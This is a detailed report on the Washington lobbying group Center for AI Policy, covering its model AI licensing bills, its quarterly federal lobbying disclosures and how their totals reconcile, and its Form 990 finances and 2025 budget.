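# The Center for AI Policy's Federal Lobbying Spending and Form 990 Finances, 2023–2025

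## What the Center for AI Policy was and what it asked Congress to do

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that lobbied the US Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI systems. Four volunteers launched it in June 2023. It had ten staff by January 2025 but had almost no money left by May. It worked on catastrophic dangers: AI that helps terrorists make bioweapons, AI that improves itself faster than anyone can follow, and people slowly losing power to machines. CAIP was not part of the Center for AI and Digital Policy or the Center for AI Safety, which have similar names.

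Two federal disclosure systems cover groups like CAIP. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires public disclosure of who lobbies the federal government, for whom, on which issues and for roughly how much money. Form 990, the annual return that tax-exempt organisations file with the Internal Revenue Service, shows their revenue, spending, assets and officers' pay. The clearest account of what CAIP hoped to get for its money comes from Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director for most of its existence. In May 2025 he posted a long appeal for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on AI safety. His account of CAIP's successes needs some caution because he was asking for money, but he was frank about its troubles.

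### Staff, tax status and strategy

None of the four volunteers had political experience. CAIP made its first few professional hires in the winter of 2023, and much of the founding group left for other projects soon after. Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had litigated product-safety cases, joined as legislative director and kept those duties after he took over the organisation. He therefore drafted the model bill, reviewed other people's bills, hired the staff and, until October 2024, wrote all the funding applications. CAIP had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year. Green-Lowe put the average over its first two years at about six full-time equivalents.

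By spring 2025 the team included three people with long experience on Capitol Hill, among them a former legislative director to a Republican congressman and a former adviser to a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley. Green-Lowe counted only two of his staff as lobbyists, who had to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. The rest of the staff did policy research, press work, organising, fundraising and administration.

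CAIP was a 501(c)(4), the tax code's category for social welfare organisations, rather than a 501(c)(3), the category for charities. Donors to a charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity must limit its lobbying and may not support or oppose any candidate for office. A charity that opts for the tax code's numerical test may spend 20 per cent of its first $500,000 on lobbying and smaller shares of the rest. On the $1.6 million a year that Green-Lowe gave as CAIP's bare minimum budget, the limit would be about $230,000. Donors to a 501(c)(4) get no deduction, but the organisation has no fixed lobbying limit and may endorse candidates as long as campaigning is not its main activity.

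Green-Lowe favored a 501(c)(4) because it could push openly for particular laws and candidates. He argued that if a group cannot tell Congress exactly what it wants, Congress will probably not find out. He somewhat overstated the contrast with charities, which can also lobby for a named bill within a limit, but a charity could not have endorsed two congressional candidates, as CAIP did in 2024. CAIP was less direct in its press releases, which described it as a "nonpartisan research organization". In late 2024, on the crowdfunding site Manifund, it gave its primary goal as persuading Congress to pass AI safety legislation.

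CAIP focused on Congress because federal laws last. Congress seldom repeals its own laws, whereas a new president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI, and Congress can override state laws. But Congress is slow, and Green-Lowe did not expect it to pass CAIP's bill in any particular year. He wanted congressional staffers to know the proposals well enough to use them after a disaster or a near miss, just as Congress passed the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. He thought the AI safety movement had already missed one such opportunity in the spring of 2023, when warnings from prominent AI figures alarmed Congress but the movement had no bill to offer.

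### The Responsible Advanced AI Act of 2024

CAIP responded to that gap with a complete draft law. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a press release dated 9 April, presented it as a framework of permits, hardware monitoring, liability and emergency powers under a new federal agency. The text may have been online earlier, because its page, the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), is dated 11 March. Soon after the launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* (2024) and quoted much of it.

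The bill sorted AI systems into tiers. A system whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of training effort) started out as "low-concern", and its developer had no obligations. A system at or above that figure was medium-concern unless it met the test for a higher tier. Its developer had to register the training plan in advance, including the maximum computation, the purpose and the location, and then test the system every month. If the system scored 80 per cent on any listed benchmark, it became high-concern, and the developer had to stop training and report. The high-concern tier covered any system with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, as well as systems at or very near the frontier of AI development, on the grounds that nobody yet fully understood them. The bill gave the new agency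 twelve months to define a fourth tier, "extremely high-concern".

High-concern systems would have needed four permits, covering a specific collection of chips, the training of a specific system, possession of a specific set of model weights (the numbers that hold what a trained system has learned) and deployment to a specific group of users. Developers would have had to apply again if they substantially added to the hardware or wanted a feature that the training permit did not mention. A grandfather clause would have covered existing systems. Developers of specialised tools such as fraud detection, weather forecasting and self-driving cars could have used a fast-track form of less than two pages.

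The agency would be called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and the President would appoint its head, subject to Senate confirmation. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. Applications would go to random panels of three human "AI Judges", who would take advice from private technical evaluators and decide within 60 days. The panels would score each application against rubrics. The rubrics for deployment included evidence that the system was "robustly aligned" (would reliably behave as intended), a plan to monitor it and shut it down if necessary, and the danger that it could replicate itself or help someone build a bioweapon. Unsuccessful applicants could go to an appeals board and then to the courts.

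The agency would also track high-performance AI hardware. Developers would owe a duty of care and face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Both private parties and the government could sue. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the system was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misalignment. Anyone who trained a system after the agency had rejected the application, or who defied an emergency order, would risk a felony conviction and 10 to 25 years in prison. In an AI-related security emergency, the President could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium, for up to a year without further action by Congress.

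Libertarian critics objected at once. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said it was the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read in his career. He cited a clause that let the agency put an urgent rule into force without the usual waiting period for congressional review, and another that let it reissue a rule Congress had struck down if one material threshold or consequence differed by at least 20 per cent. Mowshowitz, who wants frontier AI regulated, judged the bill serious and thoughtful, but he agreed with Chilson about the 20 per cent clause and would have deleted it.

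His main worry was the discretion the bill gave officials. The rubrics gave weight to an applicant's reputation and set no score that would guarantee a permit, so a company could spend a fortune on a system without knowing what would get it approved, and officials could favour firms they liked. Fixed technical rules would limit that discretion, but a developer intent on evading them would find a way around them, which is why the drafters of the 2024 text relied heavily on official judgment.

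### The 2025 revision

A year later, CAIP proposed moving some of that judgment from government to private auditors. On 29 April 2025, the Center for AI Policy (2025) released the Responsible AI Act of 2025, dropping "Advanced" from the title. Green-Lowe described it as a more Republican-friendly scheme, with more work for private auditors and less for bureaucracy. Developers of frontier systems would need independent auditors to certify that their safeguards were enough to prevent a catastrophe. A small Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand further safeguards or refuse a deployment permit.

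The new version also narrowed the bill's scope, exempting developers who spent less than $1 billion on training and makers of AI with narrow uses. The release mentions only deployment permits, with no equivalent of the separate permits for training and for weights. Data centres would have to meet minimum standards of physical and computer security and verify their customers' identities, and wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. Private parties could still sue, but only as groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damages. The new version kept the emergency powers and added compensation for innocent parties.

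Some developers already hired outside evaluators, but Green-Lowe argued for compulsory audits because this voluntary arrangement was weak. A company that doesn't have to commission an evaluation can give the evaluators a preview version of its model and very little time. Auditors would have some bargaining power if the law required the audit and an official could block the product when the audit looked inadequate. The office would need staff who can tell a good audit from a poor one, so the bill gave it special powers to recruit technical people.

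Both versions were model bills that CAIP offered to any interested legislator, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced either. Politico Pro reported at the launch that the 2024 draft had no congressional sponsors, according to a LessWrong post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) still described the revised bill as a template and named no sponsor. In it, CAIP acknowledged that the bill was ambitious compared with anything under discussion in Congress, but described its contents as close to the minimum required for humanity's survival. CAIP was willing to let a congressional office use a small part of the text without naming CAIP.

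In July 2026, after CAIP had run out of money, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a separate bill that would require independent audits of large frontier developers, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. No public evidence ties the text of this bill, the FRONTIER Act, to CAIP's bill.

### More than voluntary standards, less than a pause

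Most of the AI bills before Congress in these years dealt with voluntary standards, export controls or subsidies. CAIP supported a number of the milder ones. In July 2024 it commended four that the Senate Commerce Committee had approved. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) covered only cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. Green-Lowe thought that bills of this kind would pass whenever Congress took them up, and that other groups were better placed to help.

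He did not believe voluntary standards could work, because companies race each other to release products and a single holdout could release a recklessly unsafe system. Even a company that signs up may later find a reason to back out. His example was OpenAI, which he said broke a promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research and suffered no financial penalty. He rated state laws somewhat higher, but the federal government could override them.

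Green-Lowe rejected a pause on the development of superintelligence for practical reasons. He accepted that a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce one. But when CAIP raised the idea with congressional staff, the result was "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", whereas audits brought invitations to return and to comment on draft bills. Green-Lowe's account is the only evidence for this, and a campaigner for a pause could reply that staffers will remain unreceptive until somebody makes the case often enough. His second argument, which does not depend on congressional opinion, was that the government could not have enforced a pause even if it wanted to, because it had no list of the country's data centres and too few people who could analyse one. CAIP's bill would have begun to build that capacity. On this point CAIP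 was closer to the advocates of a pause than its pitch to staffers implied, and its 2024 text would already have given the President the power to order a moratorium in an emergency.

### What CAIP said it had done

By its own count, CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices by May 2025, or about 18 a month since it began, and had hosted 20 events. It also counted 46 appearances in mainstream media, 14 research papers and 13 administrative filings. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to staffers. As of May, the outcome of the 15 proposals it had submitted for the annual defence and spending bills was undecided.

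CAIP's influence on legislation is harder to establish. It publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. Green-Lowe also said that three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, for example to strengthen a safety office or protect its officials' financial independence. None of those three bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He would not name the offices because doing so would breach Washington etiquette. His explanation may well be true, but CAIP's strongest claim still has no outside confirmation. CAIP's lobbying disclosures cannot confirm the 406 meetings either, because quarterly LDA reports list the issues and the chambers or agencies that lobbyists contacted, but not individual meetings.

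## What the federal lobbying disclosures report

CAIP reported its lobbying spending to Congress every quarter from late 2023. It calculated the figures itself under rules that leave considerable room for judgment. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House collect these reports and explain the rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). They can query a report, but the US Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the rules.

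### How an organisation arrives at its figure

Under the LDA, a lobbyist is someone who is paid by a client or employer, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A contact is typically a call, message or meeting to influence a member of Congress, a congressional staffer or a senior executive official. An organisation with a lobbyist on its staff must register within 45 days, using Form LD-1. It then files an activity report, Form LD-2, within 20 days of the end of each quarter until it ends the registration.

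In 2023 and 2024, an organisation with in-house lobbyists could spend up to $14,000 a quarter on lobbying without registering, and a lobbying firm could earn up to $3,000 a quarter from a client, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Threshold Increases by $1,000* (2021). Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) reports that the limits rose to $16,000 and $3,500 on 1 January 2025. The change did not affect CAIP, whose known quarterly figures for 2025 are more than four times the new limit.

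The 20 per cent test only determines who has to register. Once registered, an organisation must count the lobbying time of all its employees. If a chief executive flies to Washington for one meeting with an official, the organisation counts the ticket, part of the executive's salary and the hours a research assistant spent on the talking points. Research counts if its author intended it, when writing it, for use in a lobbying contact. A CAIP paper written to brief a Senate office would therefore have counted, but not one written purely for the press. The LDA's own definition also excludes lobbying of state governments and advertisements urging voters to write to Congress.

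Under the guidance, an organisation can estimate its lobbying spending without timesheets. It may ask its professional staff what share of their time they spent on lobbying, average the answers and apply the result to its whole budget, including overheads. If it lobbies out of a Washington office, it may instead report that office's entire budget. The amounts CAIP reported are far smaller than its budget, so it must have reported only a share of its costs.

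Filers with totals of $5,000 or more are supposed to give a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. CAIP seems not to have rounded, because its known figures for 2025 are given to the dollar. A figure like $77,591 is still not precise, because it depends on somebody's estimate of how the staff spent their time.

The organisation also ticks a box for its accounting method:

- Method A uses the LDA's definition of lobbying.
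- Method B lets charities reuse the lobbying figure that they report to the Internal Revenue Service.
- Method C is for businesses, trade associations and other bodies that work out their lobbying costs under the tax rules on business deductions.

The tax definitions include state lobbying and appeals to the public, and an organisation that uses these definitions may not subtract those costs. Two groups doing identical work can therefore report different amounts. CAIP could not use Method B because it was not a charity, but the record of which method it chose is missing.

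### Who registered to lobby for CAIP

Two people registered to lobby under their own names, with CAIP as their client, before CAIP itself registered. Green-Lowe's registration took effect on 14 July 2023, within weeks of CAIP's launch, and Jakub Kraus's on 1 August. Under the LDA, a self-employed lobbyist counts as a one-person lobbying firm, so each had to report his income from CAIP, whereas an organisation reports its expenses.

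The registrations do not prove that CAIP paid either man. Unpaid lobbyists do not have to register, but those who do must file quarterly reports. *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*, a page in ProPublica's lobbying database, shows that Kraus filed a registration, a third-quarter report and a termination. The amounts that he and Green-Lowe reported are missing.

CAIP's own registration took effect on 20 November 2023, and from then on it reported its lobbying as an in-house expense. By 2025 its lobbyists were Green-Lowe; Brian Waldrip, who had worked in the House for more than 16 years; and Katherine Forscey, a former technology adviser to Representative Anna Eshoo. Green-Lowe said that CAIP had two lobbyists, evidently not counting himself.

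The Center may also have hired an outside firm. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists Cristina Antelo, Mark Williams, James Fitzella and Marisa Sanchez as hired lobbyists for a client of that name. Williams had been chief of staff to two House members, and Fitzella had worked for the Rules Committee. The team registered to lobby on "issues related to artificial intelligence and technology", filed third- and fourth-quarter reports, and then ended the engagement.

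The client may have been CAIP, but the only link is that their names are almost the same, and many names in the field are similar. CAIP's inexperienced founders did have good reason to hire people who knew Congress. Legis1, a website that summarises federal lobbying reports, describes CAIP's lobbying as entirely in-house, although a search under CAIP's exact name would miss a client registered under a slightly different one. The firm's LD-1 should give the client's address, which would probably settle the matter. Without it, the identification is a guess, and the team's fees do not belong in CAIP's total.

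CAIP did not have to name its donors on any of these forms. A registrant must list another organisation that contributes more than $5,000 to the registrant's lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in planning or supervising it. A foundation that only gives money does not have to be listed.

### CAIP's reports by quarter

CAIP reported spending $77,591 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second, according to Legis1, a secondary source. These are the only quarterly amounts available separately. A figure of $281,964 for 2024 is attributed to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles lobbying data, but the quarterly amounts for that year are missing.

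| Period | Who filed | Lobbyists | Amount | Issues and bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | Individuals, with CAIP as client | Green-Lowe; Kraus | Missing | Catastrophic risk; S.2691; Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act |
| October–December 2023 | CAIP, registered from 20 November | Green-Lowe; any others missing | Missing; $50,000 by subtraction (see below) | Missing |
| January–December 2024 | CAIP, four reports | Green-Lowe; dates for Waldrip and Forscey missing | $281,964 for the year, attributed to OpenSecrets | Mostly catastrophic risk |
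| January–March 2025 | CAIP | Green-Lowe, Waldrip, Forscey | $77,591 (Legis1) | Catastrophic risk |
| April–June 2025 | CAIP | Green-Lowe, Waldrip, Forscey | $74,165 (Legis1) | Catastrophic risk |
| July–September 2025 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

In May 2025, Green-Lowe warned that CAIP would have to shut down within 30 days unless it found new money. But its reported lobbying spending for April to June was only 4 per cent lower than in the previous quarter, which suggests that the lobbyists kept working until close to the end.

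An organisation that stops lobbying still has to file until it ends its registration, so CAIP should have filed either a termination or a report for the third quarter of 2025, but both are missing. CAIP's entry in the federal lobbying register was updated on 4 February 2026, but that could be anything from a late filing to a clerical correction.

### Why two totals circulate

Legis1 gives two totals for CAIP's lobbying spending. Its summary for the first quarter of 2025 lists $483,720 across nine filings since December 2023, and its summary for the second quarter lists $531,720 across eight filings since 2024. The second total is $48,000 larger, although it covers one fewer filing.

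The smaller total, $483,720, appears in a summary of the first quarter of 2025 but almost certainly includes the second quarter too. The 2024 figure and the two quarterly sums for 2025 add up to $433,720, exactly $50,000 less. Unrelated numbers would differ by a multiple of $10,000 only about once in 10,000 tries, so the match is good evidence that the total includes all three sums. It also supports the 2024 figure, whose only other support is its attribution to OpenSecrets.

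The remaining $50,000 probably comes from CAIP's report for the last quarter of 2023, since the registration had taken effect in November and the form calls for a round sum. It is unlikely to come from the amounts Green-Lowe and Kraus reported as individuals for the summer, because those reports were due in October and Legis1's count starts in December.

The larger total, $531,720, first appears in Legis1's first-quarter summary as the sum for one lobbyist, Forscey. The summary also lists $483,720 for Green-Lowe and $356,219 for Waldrip. These sums are not salaries, because an LD-2 gives only one amount for the whole organisation. Legis1 has apparently credited that full amount to every lobbyist named on the form. Together, the three sums come to almost $1.4 million, roughly three times what CAIP reported. The second-quarter summary then presents Forscey's sum as CAIP's total.

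Green-Lowe's sum equals CAIP's total because he was on every filing. Forscey's sum could exceed that total only if it includes money from outside CAIP's reports or counts some of CAIP's money twice. An amended report could cause such double counting. CAIP's registration, its seven quarterly reports and one amendment make nine filings, or eight without the registration, which lists no amount. If the website counted both the original and amended amounts for Forscey but only one of them for Green-Lowe, an amendment worth $48,000 would produce the exact gap. A duplicate filing of the same size would too.

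Alternatively, Forscey may have earned $48,000 as an outside consultant and reported it separately. The rounding rule makes this less likely, because a single report should have listed $50,000, but CAIP's own figures show that filers do not always round. The filings would show which explanation is right. Either way, $531,720 is a poor figure for CAIP's spending. A better figure is $483,720, which covers October 2023 to June 2025 but also comes from a secondary source.

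Even if Forscey earned the money as a consultant, adding it to CAIP's total would probably be a mistake. An organisation with in-house lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in its own reported expenses, and the firms report the same money as income, so adding the two counts the fees twice. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* seems to do this for another AI safety group. It adds $310,000 of in-house spending in 2025 to $110,000 for an outside firm, Michael Best, for a total of $420,000. If the $310,000 is the expense figure from the group's own reports, it should already include the firm's fees, and the total is about a third too high. The wiki's automated check marked the claim as unverifiable.

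For CAIP, double counting is possible only from the last quarter of 2023 onward. CAIP filed no expense reports before then, so the $483,720 total would not include any income that Green-Lowe and Kraus reported for that summer. If CAIP paid them anything in those months, $483,720 slightly understates its lobbying spending over its whole existence.

### The issues CAIP listed

In seven of the eight filings that Legis1 examined, CAIP described its lobbying issue as "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". It entered this description under three of the form's general headings: computer industry, consumer safety, and science and technology.

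The individual filings from 2023 give a little more detail, naming two proposals, according to ProPublica. One is S.2691, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, sponsored by Senator Brian Schatz, for which the filing lists an interest in "all provisions related to implementing disclosures". The other is the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, which the filing describes as a proposal to regulate AI across industries. Legis1 also reports that one of CAIP's filings mentions S.2691.

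CAIP's reports give little detail by the standard of the U.S. House of Representatives guidance. Filers must give the number of any bill they lobby on and explain the issue well enough for a member of the public to understand it from the report alone. CAIP's reports do not show that it wanted a licensing agency for frontier AI. The lack of bill numbers is partly excusable, because neither its model bill nor the draft bills that congressional offices showed it privately ever had one. But its lobbyists probably raised the bills it had endorsed, or the annual defence and spending bills, with congressional offices. If they did, the reports should have included those bills' numbers.

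Vague descriptions are common, however. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that lobbies for AI safeguards, used much the same style in a report for the third quarter of 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024). Two of its three entries read "issues related to the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". The third is more specific and lists the spending bills the group was interested in.

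### CAIP beside other lobbying spenders

That report also shows that CAIP was small even among its allies. Using Method A, Americans for Responsible Innovation reported $230,000 in expenses for three months, over four-fifths of what CAIP apparently spent in all of 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was closer to CAIP in size, if Longterm Wiki's figure of $310,000 for 2025 is right. CAIP's reports for the first half of that year total $151,756, nearly the same rate.

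The AI companies spent more than CAIP, though the gap was not yet enormous in 2024. OpenAI spent about six times as much as CAIP that year, and Anthropic about two and a half times as much. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to Mr Branding's *Why Are AI Giants Betting Big on Washington* (2025), a blog post that draws on OpenSecrets. Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000, according to Longterm Wiki.

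These secondary sources should be read with some care. TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) reported that 648 companies lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023, and called this a 141 per cent increase. The correct figure is 41 per cent, but Mr Branding and Longterm Wiki both repeat the mistake.

The technology industry spent $85.6 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). That is about 300 times what CAIP spent, but it includes lobbying on privacy, children's online safety, broadband and patents, so the comparison overstates the gap in AI lobbying.

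Counting lobbyists avoids part of this problem. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House lobbying records for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 people lobbying on these subjects in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91, Meta had 55 and CAIP had three. Most of the 3,570 also lobbied on other subjects. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the AI lobbying engagements, a measure that counts each lobbyist once per client.

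Spending on AI lobbying has kept growing since CAIP ran out of money. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent a record amount in the first quarter of 2026. In 2025, the latest year with an annual total, lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That total includes some payment for work on other issues, because firms do not have to split a client's fee by issue and Bloomberg Government counts the whole fee. It also leaves out the spending that organisations report on their own lobbying, including CAIP's $151,756 for that year.

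## What the Form 990 returns and CAIP's own budget show

A lobbying report gives one amount per quarter and doesn't cover the rest of an organisation's finances. Form 990 should cover them, but CAIP's returns for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are all missing. A secondary compilation has a few figures from one return, which almost certainly covers only CAIP's first seven months. For 2025, the best evidence is the budget Green-Lowe published in his appeal for donations.

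### The one return with known figures

Impala, a website that profiles nonprofits for grantmakers, lists the Center for AI Policy, Inc., under the employer identification number 93-2050941. (A search by name can easily turn up the Center for AI and Digital Policy instead, whose number is 86-3350258.) Impala lists CAIP's revenue as $673,200 and its expenses as $301,500, a surplus of $371,700. CAIP had assets of $399,500 and liabilities of $27,800, which leaves net assets of $371,700. The listing has no amounts for contributions, salaries or officers' pay.

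Impala assigns these figures to "the 2024 filing year", which does not mean the calendar year 2024. The surplus for the period equals the net assets at the end of it, so CAIP must have started the period with nothing. That is normal in a new organisation's first return but would be a strange coincidence in a later one. The $301,500 also could not have paid CAIP's staff for all of 2024, since it would cover fewer than two people for a year at the average cost per employee in CAIP's 2025 budget.

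The return most likely covers June to December 2023. Impala lists 1 June as the start of CAIP's fiscal year, which suggests a June-to-May year. However, 501c3 Lookup, which reproduces the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) register of exempt organisations, lists CAIP's accounting period as 12, the code for a year ending in December. (The site describes this as "a November fiscal year", apparently by mistake.) Both entries make sense if CAIP's first tax year began on 1 June 2023 and ended with the calendar year. CAIP would then have filed the return in 2024, which would explain Impala's label.

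If the return instead covered June 2023 to May 2024, CAIP would have spent only about $25,000 a month. Its reported lobbying alone averaged $23,500 a month in 2024, and it had research, press and administrative costs as well.

In its first year, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another new 501(c)(4), also raised money faster than it could hire people to spend it. It took in $718,870 in 2023 and spent $139,139, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits.

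501c3 Lookup lists CAIP with no revenue and no assets, and ranks it 2,122,480th of 2,656,690 nonprofits by assets. The zeros are missing data. The entry has no tax period, so the site must have copied the IRS register before the IRS added data from any CAIP return. The site also lists CAIP as "established in September 2023", but that is when the IRS recognised its tax exemption.

Impala lists three board members: Thomas Larsen, one of CAIP's founders; Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research. It gives CAIP's headquarters as Washington in one passage and Berkeley, California, in another.

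### The missing returns

An exempt organisation must file its return by the fifteenth day of the fifth month after its tax year ends, and can get a six-month extension on request. If CAIP's tax year ends in December, all three returns were due by 16 November 2026, the last extended deadline in the table.

| Tax year | Due date (with extension) | Return | Known figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–December 2023 (period inferred) | 15 May 2024 (15 November 2024) | Missing | Revenue $673,200; expenses $301,500; net assets $371,700 (Impala) |
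| 2024 | 15 May 2025 (17 November 2025) | Missing | None |
| 2025, or the part before any dissolution | 15 May 2026 (16 November 2026) at the latest | Missing | None |

CAIP may still have filed, because returns can take many months to reach public databases. Exempt organisations have had to file electronically for tax years beginning after 1 July 2019, according to the IRS, so any return CAIP filed should exist in electronic form. Anyone can request a copy from the IRS on Form 4506-A or ask an organisation for its three latest returns, though a defunct one may have nobody left to answer.

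Impala reports that CAIP is not on the IRS's revocation list, but this does not settle the matter either. The IRS automatically revokes an organisation's tax exemption if it files nothing for three years in a row, and since CAIP evidently filed its first return, it could not reach that point before May 2027.

The 2025 return would be the most useful for establishing when CAIP closed. An organisation that has closed ticks a box for a final return and attaches Schedule N, which lists what it did with its remaining assets. In May 2025 Green-Lowe planned to reserve enough money to pay staff for unused leave and to have the operations manager shut down the corporation in an orderly way. Without the 2025 return, it is unknown whether CAIP formally dissolved.

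### What a return can show about lobbying

Even a complete set of returns would not show CAIP's total spending on lobbying. Form 990 has an expense line for lobbying fees, but it covers only payments to outsiders, such as a lobbying firm. The pay of CAIP's own lobbyists would go under salaries, along with the pay of its researchers and fundraiser. If CAIP did all its lobbying in-house, it would correctly enter zero on the lobbying fees line in the year it reported $281,964 under the LDA.

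The fee line could still help show whether CAIP hired the team that ProPublica lists for a "Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy", apparently in 2023. If CAIP was the client and paid the team that year, the fees should appear on its first return. A zero would suggest that the client was a different organization.

Schedule C, an attachment to the form, covers lobbying and political campaigns, but most of its lobbying questions are for charities. A charity that lobbies has to add up what it spent, including staff time, because its lobbying is limited. A 501(c)(4) has no such limit and skips that part. As a result, the return of a charity that lobbies a little can show more about its lobbying than the return of a group that exists to lobby.

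Two other parts of Schedule C can apply to a 501(c)(4). One covers membership dues. Members who deduct their dues as a business expense may not deduct the share that pays for lobbying, so some organisations have to calculate that share. CAIP relied on grants and gifts, so it probably did not have to. The other part covers support for political candidates. CAIP endorsed two candidates for Congress in 2024, so its return for that year should describe the endorsements and report any spending on them.

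The form's section on programmes might be a better guide to CAIP's work. The printed instructions require both charities and 501(c)(4)s to describe their three largest programmes and give the cost of each, as seen in Partnership on AI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2026), the return of a charity that brings AI companies and civil society groups together. If CAIP listed its work with Congress separately from its research and press work, its return would show how it divided its money. But organisations define their own programmes, and CAIP may have put everything under one heading. The mission statement on Impala mentions research and advocacy, but not lobbying.

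### Why the public copy does not name donors

Organisations list their large contributors, generally those who gave $5,000 or more in the year, on Schedule B of Form 990. Charities must give the names to the IRS, which removes them from the public copy. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has been allowed to omit the names from the IRS's copy too, but it must keep them in its own records.

The amounts of large gifts are public unless they would identify the giver. CAIP's Schedule B would therefore show whether it depended on a few large gifts, but not who gave them. Foundations must name their grant recipients on their own returns, so some of CAIP's donors may be traceable that way.

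Impala's AI-written summary says, without citing a source, that no single funder provided half or more of CAIP's revenue. The amounts on Schedule B could support this claim, but it might only mean that Impala knew of no grant that large.

### CAIP's budget in May 2025

Green-Lowe said CAIP needed a minimum of about $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, to keep going with its existing team. That was roughly three times its monthly spending in 2023, if Impala's figures cover seven months. About 3 per cent of the budget ($48,000 a year) went to events, 2 per cent ($32,000) to office space and another 2 per cent to other administration.

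This leaves up to 93 per cent, or nearly $1.5 million, for the ten-person team, an average of about $149,000. That average includes health insurance and presumably payroll taxes, so the average salary was lower. The budget had no room for raises, bonuses or new staff, apart from a replacement for the communications director, who had just resigned. Green-Lowe said salaries were well below the market rate for experienced people in Washington. When CAIP offered even less in 2024, he wrote, the applicants "tended to have serious and obvious problems".

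CAIP spent so little on anything but staff that it could save much money only by cutting jobs. Green-Lowe argued that it needed the staff it had. He said its two lobbyists needed support from a public policy expert, a technical expert, a communications director and two organisers, one to recruit volunteers and the other to build relations with industry, academics and other interest groups. Somebody also had to manage the team and run the office. He was willing to cut a part-time junior research fellow, but that would have saved very little, and he thought a professional fundraiser would usually bring in more than the job cost.

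A sceptical donor could object that this was an expensive way to support two lobbyists, and that a smaller CAIP might have lasted longer. Green-Lowe answered that CAIP had already tried to manage without some of these roles. He said it lost credibility when congressional offices asked which part of the public it represented and whom it had consulted about its bill, because it had no good answer. His account of how Congress works is plausible, but he was a director defending his own budget.

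### Lobbying as a share of spending

CAIP's budget of $133,000 a month comes to $399,000 a quarter. Legis1 puts CAIP's lobbying spending at $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second, each about 19 per cent of the quarterly budget. By the second quarter, however, CAIP was running out of money and may have spent less than its budget.

This share is rough because both numbers are estimates. The $399,000 comes from a minimum budget for the months ahead rather than accounts for January to March. If CAIP's actual costs that quarter were 10 per cent higher, the share would be about 18 per cent, and if they were 10 per cent lower, about 22 per cent. The lobbying figure depends on CAIP's own estimate of staff time and on an unknown accounting method. ProPublica warns that some organisations also include costs that do not belong in these reports, such as state lobbying or other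 legal work.

The reported $77,591 is close to what two average CAIP employees cost for three months, about $80,000 with overheads, and Green-Lowe counted two lobbyists. This does not show that CAIP reported only those two people's full cost. Experienced lobbyists probably earned more than the average employee and did not lobby all day, and some of Green-Lowe's own time should have counted.

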